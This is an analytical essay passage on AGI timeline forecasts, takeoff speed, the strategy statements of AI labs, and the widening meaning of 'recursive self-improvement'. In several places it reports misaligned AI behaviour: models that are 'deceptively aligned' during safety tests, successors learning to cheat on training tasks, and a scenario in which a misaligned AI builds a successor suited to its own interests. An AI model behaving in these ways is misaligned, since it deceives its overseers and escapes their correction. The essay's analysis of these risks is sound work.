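On a lenient reading, AI may already have passed the Turing test. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* cited an experiment in which judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to act human, as the real person 73 per cent of the time. The conversations lasted five minutes, but the trader understood the market to require at least two hours. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) uses the strict reading. In October 2025, its median forecast was 10 May 2029, compared with 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI.

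If Metaculus had announced that month that only the strict test would count, consistent forecasters could not have expected weakly general AI before an AI passed the strict Turing test. Taking both medians at face value, the median for weakly general AI would have had to move almost nineteen months later, entirely because of how Metaculus interpreted three words in the criteria. This figure is approximate because far fewer people had answered the Turing test question.

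A Turing test also requires the machine to hide some of its abilities. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, observed that a bot asked for the population of Norway seems more human if it doesn't know the answer. A trader on Manifold's AGI market sold his shares early in 2026 partly for this reason. He thought companies would keep their best models from posing as people, so someone would have to build a less restricted one for the test, perhaps years later. The market's expected date was then 2036, and another trader had just posted a *Nature* article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence.

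Manifold's headline year is also a mean, so a small chance of a very late date can make it much later. When the headline year was 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for individual years and found a 62 per cent chance of AGI before 2030. The median of the same bets, on the same criteria, was therefore 2029 or earlier.

### Takeoff as a number of months

In the 2024 argument over the word "slow", one participant proposed naming two events and estimating the time between them. Metaculus had already done this with *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), which measures takeoff speed as the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast was 42.2 months in November 2024, 29.9 in mid-2025 and 28.1 by the autumn of 2026.

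In mid-2025, forecasters gave a 1.2 per cent chance that the interval would be less than about a day and a 12.1 per cent chance that it would be more than fifty years. The middle half of the forecast ran from eight months to ten years. The median is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. The forecast does not directly test Yudkowsky's prediction, because weak AGI is an easier milestone than the human-level AI from which he usually measured.

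The starting date also depends on when somebody runs the tests, so a delay in testing can make takeoff look much faster. Suppose superintelligence arrives in January 2030 and takeoff is measured from the date an AI officially passes the four weak tests. If that happens in September 2027, the measured takeoff lasts 28 months. If nobody runs the Atari test until September 2029, it lasts four months.

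Adding the median of 28.1 months to the median date of 3 September 2027 gives early January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the date Metaculus then showed for the first general AI system. The order looks absurd from the question titles alone, but the criteria may explain part of the gap, since the general AI system has to assemble a car and the weak one does not. Medians also don't strictly add up in this way, and only 357 people had answered the takeoff question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

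Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) has a different endpoint, a superintelligent "oracle". The median forecast in February 2025 was 19.1 months, so the forecast also depends on how the second event is defined.

Metaculus has also copied Christiano's rule almost word for word. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), which opened that March, asks whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. In April 2025, 221 forecasters gave this a 57 per cent chance. A version that uses eight years and two years, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), stood at 61 per cent with 45 forecasters. These questions don't require anyone to decide when an AI counts as general or superintelligent. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* links to the first one as an example of the usual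 definition.

Another forecast makes it doubtful that 57 per cent is the chance of a slow takeoff. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether this would happen before 2050, and forecasters gave it 43 per cent. A slow takeoff before 2050 requires such a doubling, so it can't be more likely than 43 per cent. Yet Metaculus plans to settle the Christiano question in 2050 too. Perhaps some forecasters ignored futures in which output never accelerates, in which case 57 per cent is the chance that takeoff is slow *if* there is one. Or the two groups of forecasters may have disagreed.

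Neither platform appears to have a question with FOOM in its title, though Manifold has several on related terms. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* requires AGI, superintelligence and serious disruption to society, politics or the environment all within six months. These criteria keep the speed of a FOOM and add an effect on the world, but they could be met even if every large company reached superintelligence together. At one point the market's probabilities were 1.3 per cent before 2025 and 1.2 per cent before 2026, which cannot both be right because the second period includes the first. Mistakes like this can go uncorrected in markets with so few traders.

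Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* stood at 78 per cent. A yes requires "strong evidence" that a generally capable AI has begun a rapid cycle of self-improvement and vastly surpassed people in most areas of thought. The site's more exact *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* stood at 66 per cent. Its first condition is that better software makes AI at least a hundred times more efficient within five years. Steady growth of about 2.5 times a year would meet this condition without the acceleration that Good's word "explosion" implies.

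### Medians without their criteria

News reports and campaigns often leave most of this out. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Metaculus predicted a "weak human-like AI" for January 2026, about 25 years earlier than it had predicted in 2020. The article gave some of the criteria, but "human-like" suggests much more than passing an exam, playing a video game and holding a conversation. When January 2026 passed without a result, a reader who remembered only that phrase might have concluded that AI had progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. The delay may have had as much to do with the video game requirement, Montezuma's Revenge, as with the overall pace of AI progress.

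PauseAI, a group campaigning to pause AI development, leaves out the criteria on its page *Timelines to AGI*. Under a question about when "AGI or superintelligent AI" will arrive, the page lists a 50 per cent chance of weak AGI by 2027, followed by a range of 2028 to 2043 from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who was 90 per cent confident in it. The page therefore presents a median for four modest tests and a much wider range for something else as answers to the same question. It also omits how uncertain the weak AGI forecast was. In July 2025, when the median was May 2027, Metaculus forecasters still gave a 25 per cent chance that weakly general AI would arrive after May 2030.

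The criteria can be stated briefly. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) listed all four tests in one sentence and added that passing them would be easier than being fully as intelligent as a person.

Forecasters know that their definitions are imperfect. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, defined AGI with an adversarial Turing test but acknowledged that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and valuable. The group told its members to interpret the definition "in spirit" to avoid annoying edge cases. This makes sense in a small group whose members can discuss what the definition means. But if some of the 1,800 people answering a Metaculus question follow its spirit and others its exact wording, the median combines answers to two different questions.

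One Manifold market on takeoff left AGI undefined. Users would vote each month on whether AGI existed and, in a second poll, on whether superintelligence did. Takeoff would count as fast if a majority said yes to superintelligence within six months of a majority saying yes to AGI. When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed. Polling users avoids arguments about Atari games, but the result could change because users changed their idea of AGI, even if AI had not improved.

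Written criteria can at least be checked. Two people who disagree about whether a system is "really" general can still agree on whether it explored all 24 rooms, and a forecaster who gave the wrong date can't excuse the error by redefining the word. They also let critics say exactly what is wrong with a question. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities might satisfy the general AI tests. Traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the tests would prove too weak. The market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable describing the system that passes as AGI.

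## Takeoff speed in the labs' strategy statements

Forecasting platforms have to specify what would settle a question, but AI companies have often used the same vocabulary in their published strategies without defining it. In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained how the company hoped to reach AGI safely.

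Altman treated timelines and takeoff as separate questions. AGI could come soon or late, and the transition from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | Little time before AGI, more after it (OpenAI's "safest quadrant") | Little time before AGI or after it |
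| **Long timelines** | More time both before AGI and after it | More time before AGI, little after it |

If time were all that mattered, this would be a strange choice, because long timelines with a slow takeoff give more time before AGI and just as much after it. The case for short timelines depends on how likely each combination is:

1. A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to learn from real systems how to make them safe, and gives society more time to adapt.
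2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI comes soon, because there will be less of a "compute overhang".
3. Developers also seem more likely to coordinate if AGI comes soon.
4. Short timelines are therefore the best route to a slow takeoff.

A compute overhang is existing hardware that a new method could use at once. Suppose AGI needs a fixed number of chips, and the world's stock of chips doubles every year. If researchers discover how to build AGI when there are just enough chips, they can expand it only as fast as factories make more. If they discover it ten years later, there will be about a thousand times as many chips as they need, and they could run a thousand copies or train a much larger system as soon as they get the hardware.

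For this argument, "slow" has to mean a long calendar time, which is close to Bostrom's definition, because experiments and legislation take months or years. Christiano's definition doesn't fit, since world output could double over four years and superintelligence could still follow AGI within weeks. The argument also requires continuity, meaning that each system must resemble the next closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

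OpenAI did not say how many months or years would count as slow. Altman also expected even a transition that began slowly to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". In that case, researchers would get most of the extra time while the systems were still fairly weak, and little of it once the systems were at their most dangerous.

### Trading time now for time later

Some forum writers who were not fully convinced by OpenAI's argument tried to make the strongest case for it. They argued that in 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, could build the most capable models, and most of them acknowledged the risks. Training also needed so much hardware that everyone could see who was doing it. A year during takeoff might be more useful than a year before it, because researchers could study powerful systems and governments tend to act only after something has happened. A ban on large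 training runs could backfire if unused chips piled up while it lasted.

Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, called the other side of this trade "burning timeline". Metaculus's forecast for superintelligence had recently moved from 2043 to 2031, which cut the time left for safety research from twenty years to eight, though he suspected that forecasters had overreacted. He guessed at three arguments OpenAI might have for accepting a shorter timeline. First, the leading developer should save its lead for the years just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have better systems to study. Second, using up easy improvements now leaves fewer for a slightly superhuman AI to find later and exploit suddenly. Third, if progress is slower near the end, the first frightening accident might come five years before superintelligence instead of five months.

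Each argument involves giving up a lot of time now for a little more later, so it works only if the later time materialises. Alexander doubted that it would. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had followed OpenAI's language models with comparable ones within months, so OpenAI had little lead to save. Safety researchers told him that existing models already gave them as much work as they could handle. He also pointed out that a company that wanted society to adapt gradually would wait after each release until it had. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's position, because it was not taking the pauses needed for the gradual transition it wanted.

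Forum readers also disagreed about whether short timelines reduce the overhang. One thought short timelines would increase it, because companies that built AGI very soon would not yet have spent nearly as much on hardware as they could. Another replied that Altman must be imagining a ten-year delay in AI research, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

Both could be right, because timelines can be long for two different reasons. AGI may take ten more years because it is difficult, with companies using every new chip in the meantime, or because research stops for ten years and then resumes. Much more hardware goes unused in the second case, so the overhang argument is stronger against a pause than against long timelines in general.

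Continuous research does not remove the problem either. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, said that a new technique often comes with an overhang of computing power, data and easy efficiency gains. His example was the rapid improvement of reasoning models from o1-preview in September 2024 to o3 the following April.

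When Altman later tried to raise money to manufacture more AI chips, a forum reader asked why anyone worried about a compute overhang would do that. The reader suspected that the overhang argument was an excuse for what OpenAI wanted to do anyway. More chips might bring AGI sooner, which Altman's reasoning supports, but they would also leave more hardware for any later method to use at once. Even if the reader was right about OpenAI's motives, overhangs could still be dangerous, and someone who took the argument seriously would have a reason to oppose new chip factories.

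Others objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. One reader agreed but still defended going faster, using made-up odds. If technology makes takeoff fast whatever companies do, acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1 per cent to zero. If takeoff speed depends heavily on unused hardware and money, acceleration raises that chance from 5 per cent to 50. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25 per cent with acceleration and 3 per cent without it. The result comes almost entirely from the jump to 50 per cent, for which the reader offered no evidence.

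### What OpenAI wrote next

In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In 2023 he had counted takeoff from the first AGI, but now he counted it from a point when he thought the world had only "something close to AGI". He included heavy investment in data centres and the gains from AI tools, which some scientists said had made them two or three times as productive. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI updating its own code with no human involved.

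If AGI arrived at the beginning of 2029 and superintelligence a year later, takeoff would last one year by the 2023 definition and about four and a half years by the new one. Under either definition, researchers would have only one year to study AGI itself, and time for that study was the benefit OpenAI had wanted from a slow takeoff.

Altman also described technological progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Such a curve has no natural takeoff point, like the reinvested interest in Yudkowsky's bond example. The "event horizon" is just as puzzling, because Vinge had called the event a singularity on the grounds that nobody could know what lay beyond it, but Altman went on to predict AI that finds new insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that the essay tried to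 reassure people about a future that would go badly by default.

That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described two schools of thought without using the word "takeoff". According to one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so society will have a chance to adapt and ordinary policy should work. According to the other, superintelligence will develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen, and governments will have to cooperate in new ways.

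The second school replaces the idea of a fast takeoff, but it combines a rapid rise in AI's abilities with AI's rapid spread through the world, which other definitions keep separate. Neither school covers a case in which a laboratory builds a superintelligence within days and regulators then keep it out of use for ten years. OpenAI did not choose between the two schools. It expected capability to progress rapidly while daily life would "still feel surprisingly constant", and suggested that the whole field might need to consider slowing down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

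Recursive self-improvement is the central term of *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He used it to mean that AI would increasingly drive its own development, and he expected AI progress to continue at its current speed into that process. The process has no agreed beginning or end, so it can't be timed the way a passage from AGI to superintelligence can.

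One of Pachocki's headings was "Pacing RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. The word "pacing" implies that companies and governments can set the speed of takeoff, which forum writers had mostly treated as something to predict. Pachocki wanted developers to keep people involved in the process and to coordinate on slowing down where necessary. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

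Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found part of this circular. Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other powerful AI, so the answer to dangerous AI was more powerful AI. His argument is perhaps better understood as one about a race, in which each developer needs to go fast because the others do. That reason weakens if they all agree to slow down.

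Pachocki's call to slow down was consistent with the 2023 strategy, in which Altman said that developers would probably need to slow down together at "critical junctures". But it raises the overhang problem again, which Pachocki did not discuss. If companies train less while factories keep making chips, the next large training run can use all the accumulated hardware.

### Google DeepMind's continuity

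Google DeepMind stated its assumptions more exactly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) defined short timelines as ones in which, before 2030, an AI matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They considered this plausible, so they concentrated on safety measures that developers could quickly add to existing methods. They also thought that AI might automate research and set off a runaway feedback loop. But they assumed "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability does not jump as long as computing power, data and research effort increase gradually.

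Continuity in this sense is compatible with a very fast takeoff. Suppose an improvement needs 10,000 researcher-years of work. Five thousand people would finish it in two years, while AI systems doing the work of 120,000 people would finish it in a month. Shah and colleagues would call both cases continuous, because they measure progress against research effort rather than calendar time. OpenAI's 2023 argument works only in the first case, because faster AI research doesn't make legislatures work faster. Google DeepMind's plan may also require AI to do much of the safety research so that it can keep pace.

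Shah and colleagues supported the assumption with evidence that large sudden jumps are rare in the history of technologies many people are trying to improve, and that scores on broad tests of AI are fairly predictable. When developers use ten times as much computing power, forecasts of those scores are off by up to 20 percentage points. Forecasts that accurate can rule out a sudden jump from very low to very high ability across all tasks, but they can't establish whether the next model will pass a particular danger threshold. Shah and colleagues accepted that some surprises would happen, and thought developers could handle them if they were neither too large nor too frequent and affected only narrow abilities. An AI that suddenly became excellent at one task might still fail at the rest of a complicated plan.

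They also used the word "Foom", with a definition that Ege Erdil and colleagues had proposed in 2024. If a given percentage improvement in AI software leads to a larger percentage improvement in the research that the AI then produces, progress accelerates, and this is a Foom. If it leads to a smaller one, progress slows down, and this is a "Fizzle". In a simple model where AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware,

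dA/dt = kA^γ, where γ = 1 + λ − β.

*A* is the efficiency of the software and *k* is a constant. λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. A Foom happens if γ is above 1, or equivalently if λ/β is above 1.

Erdil and colleagues estimated this ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, which favours a Fizzle but doesn't exclude a Foom. Their median estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. Leaving out the hardware needed for experiments biases the model's growth estimates upward, while assuming that nobody builds more chips biases them downward. Shah and colleagues reasonably concluded only that a Foom was plausible.

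This equation has the same form as the one behind Yudkowsky's rising growth rate in 2008, but the definition keeps only the threshold. It does not require the growth to be local or to reach a minimum speed. If software efficiency initially grows by 10 per cent a year and γ is 1.1, the explosion takes a century. Google DeepMind's definition would count that as a Foom, while Yudkowsky's FOOM took weeks or hours, or at most two years. Google DeepMind considers a Foom plausible, but this does not imply that the company expects one AI to outgrow everything else.

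### Anthropic's "rapid progress" and "pacing"

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published less than two weeks after Altman's statement, contains neither "takeoff" nor "timelines". Anthropic wrote that "rapid AI progress" might lead to transformative AI, perhaps within a decade, and that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift". The company said it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for one lasting years or decades.

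Anthropic's wording is easier for a newcomer to understand, and it gives rough units, which OpenAI had not done. But "rapid progress" can mean that human-level AI will arrive soon, that superintelligence will follow quickly, or both, so the phrase doesn't show which of OpenAI's four quadrants Anthropic expected.

Anthropic also did not assume that abilities would improve smoothly. It studied the largest models partly because they differ from smaller ones through "sudden, unpredictable changes". Google DeepMind later argued that general abilities tend not to jump. Both views can be right if particular skills appear suddenly while the average over many skills rises smoothly. But a company that expects surprises has more reason to test each model for new abilities, while one that trusts the average has more reason to plan from trends.

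Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since used several other phrases. Passages that Glenn Lockwood collected from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describe a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities and a "feedback loop" that might be one or two years from letting AI build its successor autonomously. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names the whole trend after an exponential curve. Such a curve has a growth rate but no start or end, so the phrase avoids arguments about when takeoff begins. It also doesn't specify how much time separates two particular systems.

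In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which he called recursive self-improvement. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, though he thought progress would "still seem fast". His plan started with outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination between governments worldwide.

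Amodei thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying those early models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is the forum argument that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, without the word "takeoff". His account of 2023 is questionable, since the researchers Alexander spoke to that year already had more than enough to study. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

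### Signs of borrowing

The companies could have picked up this vocabulary in several places. Fortune (2026) credited Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* with helping to popularise "the singularity", and Kurzweil also predicted that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. Altman wrote of a singularity and a slow "merge" in 2025, and may have taken both terms from Kurzweil. A shared word is therefore weak evidence that a company borrowed from the forums. The evidence is stronger if the company draws the same distinction as forum writers, cites them, or has employed one of them.

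| Document | Terms shared with the forums | Stronger evidence | Case for borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Timelines, takeoff, compute overhang | Separates the arrival of AGI from the speed of takeoff; Christiano was at OpenAI when he wrote *Takeoff speeds* | Strong |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Transformative AI, corrigible, deceptively aligned | Compares AI's impact to the industrial revolution, as Karnofsky had | Moderate |
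| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Short timelines, Foom | Cites Yudkowsky, Christiano and Grace | Conclusive |
| Altman, June 2025 | Takeoff, recursive self-improvement | Separates an AI that updates its own code from one that helps researchers | Moderate |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Recursive self-improvement | None; "normal technology" was Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase | Weak |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement, RSI | None; he credits Kurzweil's predictions | Weak |
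| Amodei, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Values time late in AI development above time early on; links to Pachocki's essay | Moderate |

The evidence is best for Google DeepMind because Shah and colleagues both cited and answered the forum arguments. In 2008, Yudkowsky listed five sources of sudden progress: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and unknown unknowns. Shah and colleagues expected all five to matter and agreed that cycles and recursion could greatly speed up progress in calendar time. But they denied that any of the five would make AI's abilities jump relative to the computing power and research effort used to develop it. They cited Christiano and Grace for arguments against such jumps.

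OpenAI's 2023 statement includes no such citations, but its two-by-two table is unlikely to resemble the forum discussions by coincidence. Forum writers had spent years distinguishing when AGI would arrive from how fast things would change afterward. Altman combined the two in the same way and used a technical term that few outsiders would have known.

Anthropic avoided "takeoff" but used other specialist terms. It called models "corrigible" if they accept correction, and "deceptively aligned" if they only pretend to be aligned during safety tests. Its staff therefore knew the research community's language, and they probably left out "takeoff" because they were writing for a wider public.

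By 2026 AI companies could pick up these terms from their competitors. When OpenAI published Pachocki's essay and another on research automation on the same day, Simon Willison (2026) joked on his blog that it was "RSI day at OpenAI" and that RSI (recursive self-improvement) was "their new AGI". The second essay used the abbreviation without spelling it out. Amodei linked to Pachocki's essay when he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. The people who had used the terms first were also using them to discuss the labs' proposals. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discussed Amodei's proposal under the heading "A Speed Limit to Prevent Full RSI".

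## How recursive self-improvement came to mean automated research

When OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about recursive self-improvement (RSI) in 2026, they meant AI systems doing more and more of the research that produces the next AI system. Yudkowsky had used the phrase more narrowly, for an AI that understands and rewrites the program it runs on. In the wider sense, a model helps to train its successor and may never change itself. Both senses go back to Good's idea that better machines can design better machines, so they are easy to confuse. But many of Yudkowsky's 2008 conclusions depended on the narrow sense.

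### A program that edits itself

Yudkowsky stated the narrow sense in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a 2007 book chapter. He described a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the software consultant Matt Heusser (2026) dates the text to about 2002 and thinks it may contain the first use of the phrase. However, Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary had already described an AI that recursively improves itself.

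In the chapter, Yudkowsky expected "true recursive self-improvement" to begin only after a seed AI had acquired general intelligence and a good deal of understanding.

Yudkowsky kept this picture in the 2008 debate with Hanson. The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, quotes Yudkowsky's phrase "rewriting your own source code in RAM", that is, in the computer's working memory while the program runs. Yudkowsky also wrote of the AI's metacognitive level having "collapsed to identity with the AI's object level". The object level is the thinking an AI does about an ordinary problem, and the metacognitive level is whatever determines how it thinks. Evolution shaped how humans think over millions of years, and people use that ability to solve ordinary problems. An AI that edits its own algorithms would do both jobs at the speed of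 a computer.

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro similarly described a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to do better.

### How the meaning widened

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), collects the terms that 28 publications used for such processes between 1965 and June 2026. Most of the terms occur only in the publication that introduced them. Later authors adopted only "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "recursive self-improvement", "explosive growth" and some recent names for automated AI research. The catalogue omits FOOM and lists "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" only under Christiano's name, although Bostrom had used both before him. Cunningham chose the publications, many of them by economists, so his catalogue is better evidence of which terms researchers have defined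 than of which terms people use.

Two other terms could have described the broader process, leaving "recursive self-improvement" for the narrow case of a system that edits itself, but neither caught on. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking power one gets by applying thinking power to faster computers, better algorithms or better designs for minds. This can happen without any system editing itself. In 2021 Karnofsky wrote about PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which he specified might be a single system or a collection of them.

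The terms that spread kept changing in meaning. In 2021 the researcher Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, but in 2026 he and several co-authors used it for growth whose rate keeps rising. The newer definition includes an economy that grows by 3 per cent, then 4, then 5, but excludes one that grows by a steady 40 per cent. The economist William Nordhaus put the singularity at 20 per cent, so a world economy growing at 25 per cent would have passed his threshold but not Davidson's original one for explosive growth.

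Even the newest terms are used inconsistently. In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth introduced ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", to mean systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. In another paper that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used the same acronym for a far more demanding threshold, at which each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That amounts to the work of 900 people for every one replaced.

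The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" widened in several steps. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an early version of an AI could design an improved version of itself, which covers both a program that edits itself and one that designs a replacement. In 2023 the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek wrote of automating research "so that machines can self-improve", without mentioning a machine reading its own code. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which described a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and added, "This is called recursive self-improvement." They wrote that nobody had reached this point and that it was not inevitable.

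Clark divided the term further that month in his newsletter, *Import AI*. In his "maximalist" version, an AI is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. The "prosaic" version is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves".

| Definition | What does the improving | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | An AI that understands itself | The same AI |
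| Bostrom, 2014 | An early version of an AI | A new version of that AI |
| Favaro and Clark, 2026, and Clark's maximalist version | An AI working without people | Its successor |
| Clark's prosaic version, 2026 | An AI company, people included | The company's productivity |

By the last row, the "self" is a company. Clark's prosaic version requires "compounding" gains. If AI doubles a laboratory's output once, the laboratory does as much work in the next four years as it would have done in eight at its old pace. If AI doubles the output every year, starting with the first, the laboratory does 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 years of work in the same time. A company that reported only the first doubling would therefore not yet have shown RSI, even in the prosaic sense.

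The maximalist version also need not be faster, though the labels suggest it must be. Cotra has proposed a milestone called adequacy, the point when machines in some field can first just barely keep producing without humans. An AI that reached adequacy in AI research could design its successor autonomously, as the maximalist version requires, even if it worked much more slowly than it would with human colleagues. A company with a thousand human researchers and very good AI might improve its models very quickly and still satisfy only the prosaic definition.

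### Lermen's argument

Lermen thinks that using one term for both senses hides important differences. He argues that current AI systems have no special insight into how they work. They consist mostly of numbers set during training, which are about as hard for the AI to interpret as for its developers. He therefore expects automated researchers to raise test scores by curating data, tuning settings and improving training tasks, much as human researchers do.

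Like Yudkowsky in 2008, he uses memory as his example. An automated researcher can notice that its working memory is too small without knowing how to enlarge it. It has to try a change, train a model and test whether that model is better, and the model it trains may be a different model from the researcher itself.

The delay changes the mathematics of the old argument. Suppose an AI needs four months to work out how to make itself think twice as fast. If it can install the improvement at once, the next round takes two months, then one, then half. The whole infinite series takes eight months, as in the calculation that Yudkowsky used and then gave up on the Extropians list. If each round also needs a two-month training run, the rounds take

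6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, … months,

and never fall below two. After ten months the AI has finished two rounds, and it does not reach infinite speed on any date. Its speed still ends up doubling about six times a year, a 64-fold rise, which most people would call an explosion. So slower feedback excludes a takeoff in hours but not one in a year or two. Better algorithms might also shorten the training, and companies can improve a model without training a new one from the beginning, so two months is only an illustration. But anyone who predicts a takeoff in hours has to explain why this waiting time would nearly disappear.

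Lermen also argues that an AI that could rewrite itself would probably understand how its own preferences are stored, and could take more care to preserve them. He thinks an automated researcher training a successor would face the same alignment problem as its human makers, and each generation might drift further from the original goals. He also worries that a new model will learn to cheat on training tasks designed by a less capable one.

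The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* makes a similar distinction between "hard" and "easy" RSI. If GPT-5 turned itself into something more efficient without losing any of its memories or goals, that would be hard RSI. If GPT-5 trained GPT-6 from scratch, that would be easy RSI, because the company would only have replaced its human researchers with AI ones. The post concludes that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment, but this is true only because the definition requires the goals to stay the same. A real AI that edited its own program could change its goals by mistake, and if its goals were bad to begin with, preserving them would not make it safe.

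The post draws a more hopeful conclusion about easy RSI. If a successor might destroy the AI that built it along with everyone else, the older AI has a reason to help people solve alignment or slow down. A commenter doubted this, citing *AI 2027*, in which the first AI with a strong sense of its own interests is already misaligned and builds a successor that suits those interests. The danger in that scenario is that an AI successfully passes on the wrong goals, whereas the drift Lermen describes is a failure to pass goals on.

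### What is left of the 2008 argument

Lermen accepts that each generation of AI will be better at AI research, so he still expects rapid progress. This part of Yudkowsky's argument needs the least revision, but it does need an assumption about how much better each generation will be. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in 2010. He argued that there will be AI above the human level, and that such AI will lead to AI far above it. The second step relies on what he called a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is a claim about returns to research, so the evidence for it has to come from research. It does not require a system to read its own code.

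The claim about speed also needs new support. According to Lermen, Yudkowsky thought that RSI in the narrow sense would almost certainly lead to a fast takeoff, but the case of automated research is more complicated. Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 relies on automated research to "compress so much progress into a single year". His claim doesn't require a takeoff of days, and evidence that research is accelerating supports it much more directly than it supports Yudkowsky's.

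The original argument for locality no longer holds. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs with different designs could not exchange what they had learned, so improvements would stay in the system that made them. But the improvements Lermen describes are mostly data, settings and training tasks, and companies already trade some of these. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), a post by a LessWrong contributor, describes a ten-billion-dollar industry that builds training tasks and sells them to the frontier labs by the thousand. One company could still get far ahead by keeping its methods secret or owning most of the chips, but these reasons are closer to Shulman's than to Yudkowsky's.

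Automated research also changes the warning that people must get the first AI's goals right before they switch it on. If every generation comes from a new training process, its makers have another chance to correct its goals or get them wrong, so the first system matters less relative to the training process. Lermen nevertheless thinks that either kind of improvement leads by default to humans losing control and to the end of the world. Rapid progress alone does not imply this. For automated research, his conclusion depends mainly on the drift in goals and on whether people can still notice it.

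He thinks recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense may still happen, for instance if automated researchers discover designs that an AI can understand from the inside. The two senses would then describe successive stages, with automated research leading to AI that rewrites itself.

### How "RSI" caught on

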